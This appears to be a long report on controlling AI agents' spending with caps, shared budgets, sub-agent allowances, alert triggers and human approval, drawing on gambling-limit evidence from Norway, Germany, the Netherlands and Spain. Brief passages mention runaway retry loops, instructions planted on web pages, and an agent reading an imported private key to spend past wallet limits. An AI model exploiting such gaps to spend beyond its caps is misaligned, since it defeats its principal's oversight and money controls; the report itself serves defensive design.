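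The initial amount matters because people seldom change it. In 2021 only 9% of Norsk Rikstoto's customers changed their loss limit, and most customers still had their last 2021 limit at the end of 2023. Customers who never chose a limit were automatically given one of NOK 5,000 a month. The median loss in that group was NOK 1,179 for all of 2023, so the automatic limit was irrelevant to most of them.

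The size of a customer's chosen limit is some guide to how often they bet. Customers with limits of NOK 12,001 to NOK 20,000 placed an average of 934 bets in 2023, compared with 84 among those who chose NOK 5,000 or less. Like the risk ratings for the same customers, this difference mainly reflects who chooses a high limit. It therefore doesn't help much with choosing a cap for an agent, which should depend on the job.

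### Limits based on income

The same loss can ruin one person and hardly matter to another. In the British online experiment, nearly three in five participants thought a compulsory limit should depend on income. Researchers have tried to find the level of spending that best separates gamblers who report harm from those who don't.

*The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* (Dowling, Youssef and colleagues, 2021) puts this level at 0.83% to 1.68% of gross personal income, or roughly A$500 to A$1,000 a year for someone earning A$60,000. *One size does not fit all* (Langeland, Johnsen and colleagues, 2022) used surveys of 14,630 Norwegian gamblers in four income groups. The level was lowest in the poorest group and highest in the richest, so one limit for everybody would be too high for some and needlessly low for others.

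The estimates vary widely between studies. Langeland and colleagues list earlier results ranging from €29 a year in Germany to C$75 a month in Canada, and from under 1% of income to more than 10%. Their own data also rely on people's memories of a year's gambling, recorded in broad bands.

Governments would face a larger problem if they made these guidelines binding. Only 7% to 12% of the Australian gamblers who exceeded the suggested levels reported harm, which Dowling and colleagues defined as two or more bad consequences, so a binding limit would stop between eight and 14 people for each one who reported harm. It also would not prevent the considerable harm among people who spent less.

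An agent's principal can afford to lose more if their income is higher, but their income doesn't affect what a job should cost. A student and a software company could sensibly use the same cap for the same job, even though their monthly caps should differ.

### Setting a cap from past costs

Nobody seems to have published figures on how the costs of agents' jobs are distributed, so principals have to rely on their own records. The first step is to list past jobs of the same kind in order of cost and count how many would have exceeded a proposed cap.

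A cap based on the average can easily be too low. At bwin, customers' largest daily deposits averaged €111, nearly three times the median, because a few people deposited so much. A limit of twice that average, €222, would still have stopped between 10% and 25% of customers at least once. Agents' costs are probably skewed too, since most jobs go smoothly and a few involve many retries or a long history.

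A cap that is too high lets a runaway job waste more money, and one that is too low stops jobs that would have finished. Suppose a stopped job has to start again from the beginning, with enough money to finish. The total cost of the cap's mistakes and of the runaways it catches is then

$$L(c) = (n(c) + r)(c + a)$$

Here *c* is the cap, *n(c)* is the number of sound jobs that would cost more than the cap, *r* is the number of runaway jobs, and *a* is the cost of the principal's time for each stopped job. Each stop also wastes the money spent up to the cap.

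If the software can instead pause a job and let it resume where it stopped, only the runaway jobs waste money:

$$L(c) = rc + (n(c) + r)a$$

The table applies both formulas to invented figures for 1,000 jobs. Five of the jobs loop until something stops them, and each stop uses $5 worth of the principal's time.

| Cap per job | Sound jobs stopped | Cost if jobs must restart | Cost if jobs can resume |
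|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80 | $1,275 | $475 |
| $15 | 45 | $1,000 | $325 |
| $30 | 10 | $525 | $225 |
| $60 | 2 | $455 | $335 |
| $120 | 0 | $625 | $625 |

If jobs have to restart, the best of these caps is $60, which stops two sound jobs in 1,000. If they can resume, the best is $30. Saving an agent's progress therefore makes a tighter cap worthwhile and, in this example, cuts the cost by more than half, from $455 to $225.

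A very low cap can be worse than none. If each of the five runaway jobs cost $235, like the Claude Code loop, they would waste $1,175 without a cap, slightly less than the $1,275 wasted with a $10 cap and no way to resume. But this depends on someone noticing each loop by the time it has cost $235. If each cost $2,150, like the most severe case in Khan's catalogue, the five would waste $10,750, far more than with any cap in the table.

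The formulas leave out the cost of delay. If a job has a deadline, stopping it an hour beforehand may cost far more than $5, which justifies a higher cap.

An agent that knows its budget from the start may be able to avoid a hard stop. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments in which agents worked through multi-step projects with 80%, 50% or 30% of the money they would have used without a limit. In one version, a model divided the money among the steps. In the other, the model only estimated how much each additional dollar would improve quality at each step, and an ordinary algorithm calculated the best division. The second method preserved more quality, and its advantage grew as budgets shrank and projects became harder. Talgam-Cohen helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the result suggests that a principal should tell the agent what a normal job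 costs, let fixed software divide up the money, and set the cap above the normal cost for emergencies.

A cap can also stop an agent partway through a set of related purchases. An agent with a $200 cap might book a non-refundable flight for $180 and then be unable to pay $90 for the hotel. Spending has stayed under the cap, but the principal has paid for a flight they may not be able to use. When purchases depend on each other, the agent should price all of them first, and the software should check the total against the cap before allowing the first payment.

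Small samples can also be misleading. Suppose a principal sets the cap at the highest cost among 20 past jobs. There is a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that all 20 were among the cheapest 95% of jobs, in which case the cap will stop more than 5% of sound jobs. For a new kind of job, it is safer to start with a cap several times the highest cost so far, watch the first runs, and lower the cap as records accumulate.

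Records made under an old cap understate the cost of jobs that the cap stopped. A job stopped at $30 is recorded as a $30 job, although it might have needed $35 or $300. If many entries sit exactly at the cap, much as Dutch losses bunched at €700 after the new rules, the principal can't tell from the records how much higher the cap should be. To find out, they need to let some of those jobs run past the cap under supervision. Old records also become less useful when the model or prices change, so the principal should repeat the exercise whenever that happens.

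Caps on each job based on past costs may add up to more than the principal can afford. If jobs cost $5 on average and the principal can spare $100 a month, the monthly cap should be $100, which pays for about 20 jobs. Cutting the cap on each job to $3 to fit in more jobs would waste money, because many would stop before producing anything useful.

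## Making one cap cover every account, wallet and sub-agent

A monthly cap of $100 limits an agent's spending to $100 only if it counts everything the agent can pay with. An agent with a company card, a stablecoin wallet and a key to a model provider, each with its own $100 cap, can spend $300 in a month without exceeding any of them. In gambling, Germany is the only country in Marionneau and colleagues' review that had a cap covering a customer's accounts across competing companies.

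### Germany's single total

The German system, LUGAS (*Länderübergreifendes Glücksspielaufsichtssystem*, roughly "cross-state gambling supervision system"), has a limit file that holds each online gambler's monthly deposit limit and their deposits so far that month. The law governing the file is *§ 6c Selbstlimitierung; Limitdatei für Glücksspiele im Internet*, available on Bavaria's legal website, Gesetze Bayern.

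Gambling companies must ask each new customer to choose a monthly deposit limit that covers all companies together, or to keep the one they already have. Nobody can play without a limit. The maximum is normally €1,000, but companies may show that figure only to customers who try to enter more, presumably so that people don't read it as a suggestion.

Suppose a customer with a €1,000 limit has already deposited €600 this month at various sites and now asks to deposit €300. Before completing the deposit, the company sends the customer's identity and the amount to the limit file. The new total would be €900, so the file records the €300 and the company can go ahead. If the customer then tries to deposit another €300 at a different site, that company must refuse. The file reports that €100 is left, and the customer can try again with €100 or less.

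This is a gross limit on deposits in a calendar month, so withdrawals are not subtracted from the total. A customer can change the limit through any company, and the new amount applies at all of them. Reductions take effect at once and increases after seven days.

The file identifies people by their name, address, and date and place of birth, or by a pseudonym that stands for these details, so opening a new account doesn't give someone a new allowance. The file also records each deposit on approval, without waiting for the money to arrive. If someone with €400 left requests €300 from two companies at nearly the same moment, the first request should leave €100 and the second should fail.

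A second file in LUGAS records whether a player is active with a company. It prevents people from gambling with two companies at once and makes them wait five minutes when they switch.

### A counter that many companies joined late

A central counter can include only the deposits that companies report to it. According to an interim evaluation by the German states (Länder, 2024), Germany's central files had been running since 1 July 2021, and companies were supposed to connect before they took any bets. Many state lottery companies and lottery agents connected only in July 2022, partly because their software suppliers had received the technical specifications shortly before the launch.

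Sports-betting companies delayed connecting for a different reason. They raised concerns about data protection, and many challenged the licence conditions on limits in court. In May 2022 the authorities set a deadline and warned that they would reassess whether the companies were reliable enough to hold a licence. Most connected between July and December that year, and a few only in 2023. From January 2023 companies also had to report any raised limits to the file, but most betting companies didn't until the regulator stepped in that May. For at least a year, then, Germany's single limit left out much of the betting market.

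The states' expert advisory council supports a limit across companies but cites research suggesting that €1,000 is clearly too high, because people with gambling disorders spend considerably less than that in an average month. Account records from one German slots site also suggest that the maximum rarely takes effect. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that only 76 of 1,000 customers there had ever deposited €1,000 in a month, although some may have spent more at other sites.

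The Länder thought it was too early to say whether the amount should change. Their full evaluation was due by 31 December 2026 but isn't out. *Evaluation of Germany's gambling regulation delayed until 2027* (Goodman, 2026) reported on 4 December that publication was unlikely before late spring. The limit began more than five years ago, and there is still no official assessment of whether it has reduced losses.

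The limit file alone can't be used to follow gamblers' spending over time, because the law requires the authorities to delete each month's deposit records as soon as the month ends. This protects gamblers' privacy. Companies also keep more detailed records on separate servers. The regulator plans to use these records more from 2027, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling*. By 2025 LUGAS was processing data from more than 60 companies and about five million registered players.

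### Extra accounts in the Netherlands

The Dutch €700 threshold applies separately at each company, which gives players a reason to open more accounts. At first the regulator saw no sign of this, but that changed in the second half of 2025. Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* reports that the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million. About 500,000 people gamble each month, so that is roughly 2.8 accounts per person, up from 2.6 if the number of players was the same six months earlier.

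The regulator thinks the deposit rules probably caused the increase. Its chairman, Michel Groothuizen, wrote that some people may be opening another legal account to avoid a check on their finances and others may be moving to illegal sites. The increase is small and could have other causes, such as sign-up bonuses. It appeared only about a year after the rules began, so an evaluation in the first few months would have missed it.

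Many Dutch politicians now favour a single limit across all licensed companies. Groothuizen expects that this would stop people from avoiding the limit by moving between legal sites but not by switching to illegal ones, and that the number who switch would depend partly on how high the limit was.

### How many gamblers leave the licensed market?

German gambling companies argue that strict limits drive away customers, especially those who spend the most. Their trade associations have repeatedly called for looser rules, and SBC News reports that several organisations put the licensed share of Germany's online gambling below 50%. Critics add that the regulator learns nothing from LUGAS about players who have moved to unlicensed sites. They are right, because the system's records look the same whether someone has moved to an illegal casino or given up gambling.

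Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show that the deposit limit caused the problem. Before 2021, Germany banned most online gambling and had a large illegal online market, so many people who use unlicensed sites may never have used a licensed one. Those who did move may have wanted to avoid a different rule, such as the €1 maximum bet on licensed slots that applied until July 2026.

Such estimates also depend heavily on the method. *Newsletter August 2026* (2026), from Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel, a research centre at the University of Hohenheim, reports that the Swedish regulator put the licensed share of its market at 84% in 2025, the average of 89% from a survey of players and 78% from an analysis of web traffic. The licensed share was 96% for sports betting and 81% for online casinos. The choice of measure matters even more in the Netherlands, where legal sites have about nine-tenths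 of the players but take about half the money. A regulator could cite the first figure and a trade association the second.

Surveys that ask people what they did after reaching a limit are more relevant, but they have their own problems. In February 2022 the German slots site asked its 1,000 customers this question. Of these, 605 said they had reached the maximum deposit limit, and 253 of those (42%) said they had carried on gambling. Among the people who carried on, 51 named other online companies that followed the German rules, 48 named online companies that didn't, and 15 named venues such as arcades. These answers account for fewer than half of the 253.

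The figure of 605 is hard to reconcile with the 76 customers whose accounts show deposits of €1,000 in a month. Some people probably meant a lower limit they had set themselves, and others may have made most of their deposits elsewhere. The survey also took place before most betting companies had connected to LUGAS. Even with every company connected, LUGAS wouldn't have stopped everyone immediately, because a deposit limit doesn't prevent people from betting money already in another account.

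If the figures are taken at face value, about 8% of those who said they had reached the limit moved to websites that ignored the German rules. The share of money that moved could be much larger, because the people who carried on gambling had been depositing and betting more than those who stopped.

By contrast, very few customers in the Norsk Tipping survey said they gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit. But Norway's maximum loss is higher than Germany's maximum deposit, and customers had fewer legal alternatives because Norsk Tipping, the state company, offers all the country's legal online casino games. Neither survey included customers who had left the company for good.

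The evidence suggests that some gamblers move to unlicensed sites, but nobody has measured how many do so because of deposit limits. A central counter can't prevent this, so Germany also tries to cut off payments to these sites. By late 2023 the regulator had begun proceedings against 35 payment companies, and the Länder judged that customers could hardly deposit money at the largest unlicensed sites. That success may have been temporary or incomplete. An investigation by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and its partners, described by Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel, found about eight million visits from Germany to a single unlicensed group's websites in May 2026.

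### Listing everything an agent can pay with

An agent's principal starts from a better position than a gambling regulator, because an agent can pay only with the credentials it has or can get hold of, while a gambler can always find another bank card or website. The principal can therefore begin by listing those credentials. The list should include every card, wallet and key to a paid service, as well as any account where the agent could sign up for a service and pay later. An employee's card saved in a web browser belongs on the list if the agent uses that browser.

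Ideally, every payment passes through one piece of software that keeps a single total, as gambling deposits in Germany do. The software should keep that total for the principal or the job, because if it keeps a separate total for each agent, every new sub-agent starts at zero, like a Dutch gambler who opens another account.

When accounts can't share a counter, perhaps because a card company and a model provider have no way to exchange totals, the principal can divide the money among them. A principal with $100 a month to spend might cap the card at $50, the wallet at $20 and the model key at $30. The agent can't spend more than $100 in total, but it may run out of money for model calls while $40 sits unused on the card.

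### Ten sub-agents and $100

A shared total can still fail in the way Khan demonstrated, when several sub-agents check it before any of them has recorded its spending. Suppose $100 remains in a credit card's monthly budget and ten sub-agents each try to buy something for $40. If all ten check the total within the same second, each sees $100 available and goes ahead, so the card is charged $400.

Khan's remedy of reserving the money during the check works here too. The first request leaves $60 and the second leaves $20. The remaining eight fail because $20 isn't enough.

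| Method | Purchases | Spent | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the budget, then pay | Up to 10 | Up to $400 | As little as −$300 |
| Reserve the money, then pay | 2 | $80 | $20 |
| Give each sub-agent $10 in advance | 0 | $0 | $100 |

Dividing the money equally in advance is just as safe, but here it makes the budget useless because no sub-agent can buy a $40 item with $10. Khan ran into the same problem when three sub-agents split a budget of 60 units equally. Each had 20, less than the 31 the software required for a call, so none did any work. With 100 units, each had 33, and all three finished, using 69 in total. Equal shares work well when every sub-agent needs about the same amount and there is enough for all of them. If only a few will need to buy anything, a shared budget with reservations wastes less.

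Reservations go to the sub-agents that request them first, whose purchases may not be the most useful. If that matters, the main agent can collect all ten requests and choose two before reserving any money.

The reservation also has to happen in a place that all the sub-agents share. If they all run inside one program, a lock, which makes parts of a program take turns, is enough. If they run on different servers, each with its own copy of the total, two servers can each approve spending the same last $40. Khan's method works only within a single program. For larger systems, he recommends a separate shared service, which would do the same job as the German limit file.

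### How much to reserve, and when to release it

For a purchase, the software can usually reserve the exact price, including tax and delivery. The cost of a language model call isn't known until the model finishes writing, so the software has to reserve the most the call could cost and return the difference afterwards. Tools that count a call's cost only after it finishes can't prevent the call that breaks the cap. Khan tested two such tools on a retry loop, and both went over budget in all 30 runs.

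High estimates can also stop an agent before it reaches its cap. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. In a trial with real model calls, an agent had 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost just over four cents, and refused the other 18. Each call cost less than a fifth of a cent, but the software reserved about a full cent for each one, and slightly less than that remained.

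Better estimates let the agent use more of its budget. Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduces the reservation to 1.0 to 1.1 times the real cost, but in Khan's tests this added roughly 1 to 1.7 seconds per call. The delay hardly matters before a $40 purchase, but it would slow down an agent that makes thousands of short calls.

Reservations can be too small for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers may charge for this hidden text even though the usual limit on the length of the answer doesn't cover it. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own settings for the amount of reasoning as the main control, with reservations as a second layer.

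The software also needs a rule for releasing reserved money after a payment error. If a seller clearly rejects a payment, the money can go back into the budget. But if the connection drops before the seller replies, the payment may have gone through, and software that returns the $40 at once could let another sub-agent spend it again. It is safer to keep the reservation until the card or wallet records show whether the payment went through. Khan's system is stricter and doesn't return the reservation for any failed call, which protects the cap but lets a series of harmless errors use up the budget.

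### Passing a budget from agent to agent

Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, and the main agent may not know how many there will be. One cap can still cover them all if each agent that delegates work also hands over part of its own allowance. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does this. Suppose the main agent has $100 and gives a sub-agent $40, keeping $60. If the sub-agent then gives $15 to another, it keeps $25. The three allowances of $60, $25 and $15 still add up to $100, and the total stays the same however many times the agents divide them.

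The library applies this rule to tokens and tool calls as well as dollars. It also will not create a sub-agent without a limit on any resource that is limited for its parent. Otherwise, an agent with $60 could hand its work to a sub-agent with no limit.

Version 0.0.3 had two faults, which Sikaroudi fixed in version 0.0.4. It accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could give a sub-agent −$50 and end up with $150. It also let agents carry on after their dollar budget had run out.

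The negative-amount mistake is easy to make, because the subtraction is correct and the programmer only has to forget that someone might enter a number below zero. A principal who relies on a library like this should test it with zero, negative and very large amounts, and check after each handover that the allowances still add up to the original budget. The principal may also want to find out who reports the spending. Concordat's software counts tokens and tool calls, but it doesn't have model prices, so the developer's program has to report each step's cost in dollars. If that program leaves out a charge, the software doesn't deduct it from the dollar budget.

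### A wallet with one budget for several networks

Stablecoins can move over many separate payment networks, and a wallet with a separate limit on each would multiply the principal's cap. Circle, the company that issues the stablecoin USDC, avoids this in its wallet for agents, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026). The principal can cap each payment and total spending over rolling periods of a day, a week and a month. These rolling budgets are shared across all supported networks that are compatible with Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. If the daily cap is $50, an agent that spends $30 on the Base network has $20 left for the day on Arbitrum.

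Circle's wallet checks the limits before it signs a payment, and even very small payments count towards the total. A principal can't test the limits with play money, because they don't apply on the test networks that developers use for trial runs. A payment that goes through on a test network therefore doesn't show whether the real wallet would allow it.

The shared budget also covers only payments that the wallet signs under these rules. If a developer imports a private key (the secret code that authorises payments) and stores it on their own computer, payments made with that key bypass the limits. An agent that can read the key can spend any money the key controls, even after the wallet's daily budget has run out. The principal should keep such keys where the agent can't reach them, or limit the money those keys control to an amount the principal is willing to lose.

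## Setting warnings and triggers below the cap

An agent with a $200 cap can waste all $200 before the cap stops it. The cap may also stop it halfway through a useful job. To reduce both risks, the principal can set a warning for when spending nears the cap, or a trigger that responds to how the agent is spending. Gambling companies use both methods, and several studies have tested them on real customers.

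### Reminders as a limit approaches

Norsk Tipping sends customers a message when they have lost more than 80% of the monthly limit they chose. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018), in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*, studied 7,884 people who got this reminder between January and March 2017. They matched 4,692 of these people with customers who got no reminder but were of the same sex and age group, played the same kinds of game and had bet about as much. They compared each group's gambling in January to March with its gambling in May to July.

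Both groups gambled more in the later period, but the increase was smaller among people who had received a reminder, so the reminder at best prevented part of the increase. Their expected losses, calculated from their bets and the games' odds, rose by an average of 10%, compared with 55% for the matched customers.

Even that is uncertain, because the matched customers must generally have had higher limits or better luck to bet as much without nearing their limits. The reminded customers' lower limits could explain some of the gap, and Auer and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of those limits from that of the reminders. Their main result, that 64% of reminded customers did better than their matches, is also weaker than it looks. They assumed the figure would be 50% if reminders had no effect, but they compared each customer with the average of about 17 others. A few heavy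 gamblers raise such an average, so more than half of customers would probably fall below it anyway.

Reminders had no detectable effect on the tenth of reminded customers with the highest losses. In this group, 23% had a high-risk rating and 38% had raised their limit at least once in three months. Many of the heaviest gamblers had no match among customers without a reminder, because nearly everyone who gambled that much had received one.

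Laboratory results are more encouraging. Harris and Griffiths describe an experiment in which 59 students set a limit and played a simulated slot machine. About 90% of those who saw a pop-up reminder kept to their limit, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Tabri, Hollingshead and Wohl (2019) found in *A limit approaching pop-up message reduces gambling expenditures* that a message shown before players reached their limit reduced spending, except among people whose self-image centred on money.

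*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 18 papers on pop-ups of all kinds. On average, the messages changed gambling behaviour by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But most of the studies took place in laboratories, and only two followed participants afterwards, for two weeks at most.

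On real gambling sites, most people ignore these messages. Auer and colleagues cite a study of a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. The number of players who stopped at that point rose from five to 45, still under 1% of those who got that far. A longer message telling players that few people play so many games roughly doubled the share who stopped, from 0.67% to 1.39%.

### Forced breaks

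A break at least makes people stop for a while. Norsk Tipping used to interrupt online players for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, tested longer breaks on 21,129 players in spring 2020. They randomly assigned 60% to the usual break and the rest to one of seven variations, including the three new ones below.

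| Break | Half were playing again within | A quarter stayed away for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (usual version) | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 90 seconds, with a log-out button | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes, with a log-out button | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes, with a log-out button | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

These times are counted from the end of the break, so the longest break kept some people away for much longer than it required. But players in every group, whatever the length of their break, bet about a fifth less in the hour after they returned than in the hour before the break. That fall probably happened because unusually intense sessions tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Showing players how much they had bet and lost that day didn't clearly change how long they stayed away.

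The effect mostly disappeared after the longer breaks ended. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, followed players until the end of July, after the 90-second break had returned for everyone. Only players who had had more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited clearly longer than before, by 60% to 66%.

In a British trial of a different trigger, the gambling company Skillonnet began blocking customers for an hour after their tenth deposit in a day. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) compared the 27 days before the change, made in August 2021, with the 27 days after it. Among customers who made ten deposits in a day, the share who made an eleventh that day fell from 73% to 32%. Some of that fall is automatic, because someone blocked at 11:30 pm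 can't deposit again before midnight. The next day, these customers were as likely to deposit as before the change, and slightly more likely to bet.

### The signs Dutch companies must watch for

Dutch gambling companies must monitor customers' behaviour in real time. In their comparison of six countries, Auer and Griffiths list warning signs that include trying excessively to win back losses, complaining repeatedly about not winning, paying by credit card or by several methods, and gambling after midnight or for more than six hours in a day. The law firm Blenheim (2025) adds urgent or repeated requests for bonuses.

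When a company detects critical behaviour, it must block the account until it has intervened, and it has an hour to do so. SBC News' *Netherlands launches new responsible gambling policy with immediate effect* (2024) reports that companies must also monitor around the clock. A year earlier, the regulator examined ten companies and concluded that too many were slow to act, according to DutchNews' *Gaming sites ‘not doing enough to prevent gambling addiction’* (2023).

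The intervention can be a phone call, an email or a pop-up. Under guidance from Kansspelautoriteit (2026), it should match the seriousness of the signs, and companies needn't try the mildest step first. For mild signs, a company can presumably meet the deadline with a pop-up, though most customers will ignore it.

Companies also have to decide how many signs are enough. Under the rule published in Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch official gazette, a reasonable suspicion can rest on one or more signs. Bird & Bird's *Update on affordability measures announced by the Dutch Gambling Authority* says one is often too few to justify intervening. Germany has a stricter rule for customers with deposit limits above €1,000. If they meet three of several criteria, the company must report them to the regulator and return their limit to €1,000.

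Spain uses a simpler sign, classing customers as intensive gamblers if they have net losses of at least €600 a week (€200 for young adults) for three consecutive weeks. The company must then send them a warning and a monthly summary, and block their credit card deposits.

The Spanish threshold is easy to check, whereas Dutch companies have to judge what counts as "excessively" chasing losses. But the Spanish threshold applies late, because a customer must first lose at least €1,800. It also misses customers whose losses fall below the weekly amount in the middle week, such as someone who loses €5,000, then €500, then €5,000.

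### How well do the signs identify harm?

*Markers of Risk*, by the Dutch regulator Kansspelautoriteit, cites a review of 58 studies that found high-risk gamblers tend to gamble more intensively, deposit more often and play late at night. The regulator acknowledges that researchers don't agree on which signs matter most, partly because each study tests a different set.

Few studies check the signs against an independent measure of who has a problem. Many instead use self-exclusion, in which customers bar themselves from gambling. But some people who exclude themselves aren't at risk, and many who are at risk never do it. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) describes a study in which a fifth of the people who excluded themselves had gambled online for less than 24 hours.

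The regulator's own data have the same gap. In one month, 7% of accounts made ten or more deposits on at least one day, excluding people who gambled only occasionally and lost little. The data can't show how many of those account holders had gambling problems, or how many people with gambling problems deposited less often. Kansspelautoriteit also warns against relying on large losses as a warning sign, because most people with gambling problems don't lose extreme amounts.

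Without a comparison group, a fall in losses after a phone call is weak evidence that the call worked, because many customers gamble less the following month even if nobody contacts them.

### Five triggers for an agent

A principal has an easier task than a gambling company because it mainly wants to know whether the payments make sense, while the company has to infer distress from them. The settings in this table are examples, and the right ones depend on the job.

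| Trigger | Example setting | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rate | More than $20 in an hour, across all sub-agents | A large job that begins with many model calls |
| Repeated failed payments | Three failures in a row with one seller | The seller's website is down for a few minutes |
| New payee | First payment to any seller | The principal wants something unusual |
| Spending without progress | $10 since the last completed step | A long step that is nearly finished |
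| Rising share of the cap | 80% of the money spent, under 60% of the job done | The most expensive step came first |

The spending rate determines how long the principal has to react:

$$t = \frac{C - S}{v}$$

Here *C* is the cap, *S* is the amount spent so far and *v* is the rate of spending. With a $200 cap, a Norwegian-style reminder would arrive at $160. An agent that spends $50 a minute would use the remaining $40 in 48 seconds, before most people had read the message. The Claude Code loop in Khan's catalogue spent about $2.45 an hour, and at that rate the $40 would last more than 16 hours. A message is enough for the slower agent, but the software has to pause the faster one automatically.

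Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If normal spending exceeds the threshold in 1% of hours, and the hours are independent, the trigger will go off at least once on about 21% of days (1 − 0.99²⁴).

For failed payments, the trigger needs the reason for each failure. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype payment system for agents that logs the time, amount and outcome of each request, with a reason for every refusal. The prototype's budget checks only allow or block a payment, but a trigger could use the same log. If the daily budget has run out, every retry will fail until the next day, so the trigger should stop the agent after one refusal. After a dropped connection, the agent should be allowed a few more attempts, provided the software first checks that the original payment didn't go through. The trigger should also count failed tool calls, so that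 it catches retry loops.

A new-payee trigger works before any money moves, so it helps against fraud and instructions planted on a web page. It doesn't help with a bad order from a familiar seller. A café's agent could order 3,000 gloves from its usual supplier without setting off the trigger, so a principal may want a separate one for unusual quantities.

Spending without progress is an agent's closest equivalent to chasing losses. With the $10 setting, the trigger would have caught the Claude Code loop after about four hours instead of four days. But progress must be measured by something outside the agent, such as a test that passes or a delivery that arrives. If the software relies on the agent's own reports, an agent that mistakenly reports finishing a step will reset the count.

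The share of the cap spent means little unless the principal also knows how much of the job remains. An agent that has spent $160 of a $200 cap will probably stay within it if 95% of the work is done, but if only 40% is done, the job will cost about $400 at the same rate. The principal is better off learning this at $80 than at $160, and can do so by comparing spending with progress at several points, starting well before 80% of the cap.

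### Signs that don't carry over

Several of the Dutch signs make little sense for agents. A person who gambles at 3 am may be tired or unable to stop, but an agent works the same way at any hour. Night matters only because the principal is probably asleep, which is a reason to use automatic pauses until morning instead of messages. A six-hour session is also normal for an agent with a long job.

Complaints about not winning have no useful counterpart in agents either, because what a language model writes about its losses is weak evidence of what it will do next. Paying by credit card can suggest that a gambler is using borrowed money, but it isn't a similar warning sign in an agent, which uses whatever card its principal provides. An agent should be stopped at once, however, if it uses a payment method that its principal never provided.

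Comparing a customer with other customers works only if their agents do similar jobs. An agent that buys parts for a factory will always look extreme beside one that buys groceries. It is better to compare an agent's spending with what it spent on past jobs of the same kind.

### 209 alerts, nine of them right

Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alerts when bad purchases are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 purchases a day, of which ten are bad. A trigger that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag nine bad purchases and about 200 good ones (2% of 9,990), so only about 4% of its alerts are correct.

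That is one alert every seven minutes, day and night. If each takes two minutes to check, someone spends about seven hours a day to find nine of the ten bad purchases. At the same rates, a household whose agent makes ten purchases a day would get about 73 false alarms and three correct alerts a year. The household could easily check them all, but people may stop looking after 20 or 30 false alarms in a row.

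Requiring a second trigger to fire as well can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the second trigger catches 80% of bad purchases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first trigger's.

| Rule for sending an alert | Alerts a day | Bad purchases caught | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger alone | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| Both triggers | 17 | 7 | 42% |
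| Either trigger | 699 | 10 | 1% |

If the company requires both conditions, it has 17 alerts to check instead of 209, but it misses about three bad purchases a day instead of one. Accepting either condition catches nearly all the bad purchases but produces far too many alerts for most companies to check.

These figures hold only if the two triggers' errors are unrelated. A high spending rate and a rising share of the cap often occur together, since a large but legitimate job causes both. If the second trigger also flagged half of the legitimate purchases flagged by the first, about 100 false alarms would remain. Pairing a trigger for new payees with one for unusual quantities would probably work better.

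Another kind of second condition is that the same sign must persist, as Spain requires. This filters out brief peaks but delays the response. If nothing happens until an agent has spent more than $20 an hour for three hours in a row, it will have spent more than $60 by then.

An automatic pause doesn't make a trigger more accurate, but it changes what an alert is worth. Without a pause, the money may have gone before anyone reads the message. With one, the purchase waits for a check, and so do the 200 good purchases that the trigger flagged by mistake. If the check always gives the right answer, pausing is worthwhile when

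$$bL > gd$$

where *b* is the number of bad purchases flagged, *L* is the loss from each, *g* is the number of good purchases flagged and *d* is the cost of delaying and checking each of those. For the first trigger alone, a bad purchase has to cost at least 22 times as much as a needless delay. If a delay costs $5, that means about $111. When both conditions must hold, the figure falls to about $7, so the company can afford to pause much smaller purchases.

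A pause should normally cover only the suspicious purchase, so the agent can continue its other work. But if the trigger is a fast spending rate or a run of failures, pausing the whole agent and its sub-agents is safer, because the next payment is likely to have the same fault.

The Dutch rule, which keeps an account blocked until someone intervenes, is a better model for pausing an agent than the Norwegian play break, which ends automatically. A timed pause helps only when the fault is temporary, such as a seller's website being down.

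## Human approval of purchases and of higher limits

An agent that has paused at a trigger or reached its cap needs a human decision before it can continue. The principal may have to approve one purchase, such as a $90 train ticket, or raise the limit, which permits purchases that nobody has proposed yet. Approving the wrong ticket costs at most $90, but raising a monthly cap from $200 to $1,000 can cost an extra $800 every month until someone lowers it, so a limit increase deserves a slower procedure.

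### How gamblers raise a limit

In Britain, the Gambling Commission's rule RTS 12D covers changes to the limits that gamblers set for themselves. A company may raise a limit only if the customer asks, at least 24 hours pass, and the customer then confirms the request. Reductions take effect immediately unless a technical fault prevents it.

Suppose a customer with a weekly limit of £50 asks at 8 pm on Monday to raise it to £100. The higher limit can't begin before 8 pm on Tuesday, and if the customer ignores the request for confirmation, the limit stays at £50. If the rule required only the wait, a request made on a bad evening would take effect the next day even if the customer had forgotten about it.

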